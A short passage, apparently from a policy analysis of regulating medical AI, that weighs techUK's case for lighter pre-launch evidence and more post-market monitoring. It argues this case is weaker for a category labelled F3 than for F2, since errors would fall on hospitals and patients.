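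Industry wants lighter requirements before launch in return for more monitoring afterwards. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, argues that requiring extensive evidence upfront suits static products and risks delaying useful AI. This argument is stronger for F2 than for F3, because relying on later monitoring would leave hospitals and patients to discover errors in F3 that a trial could have revealed before launch.
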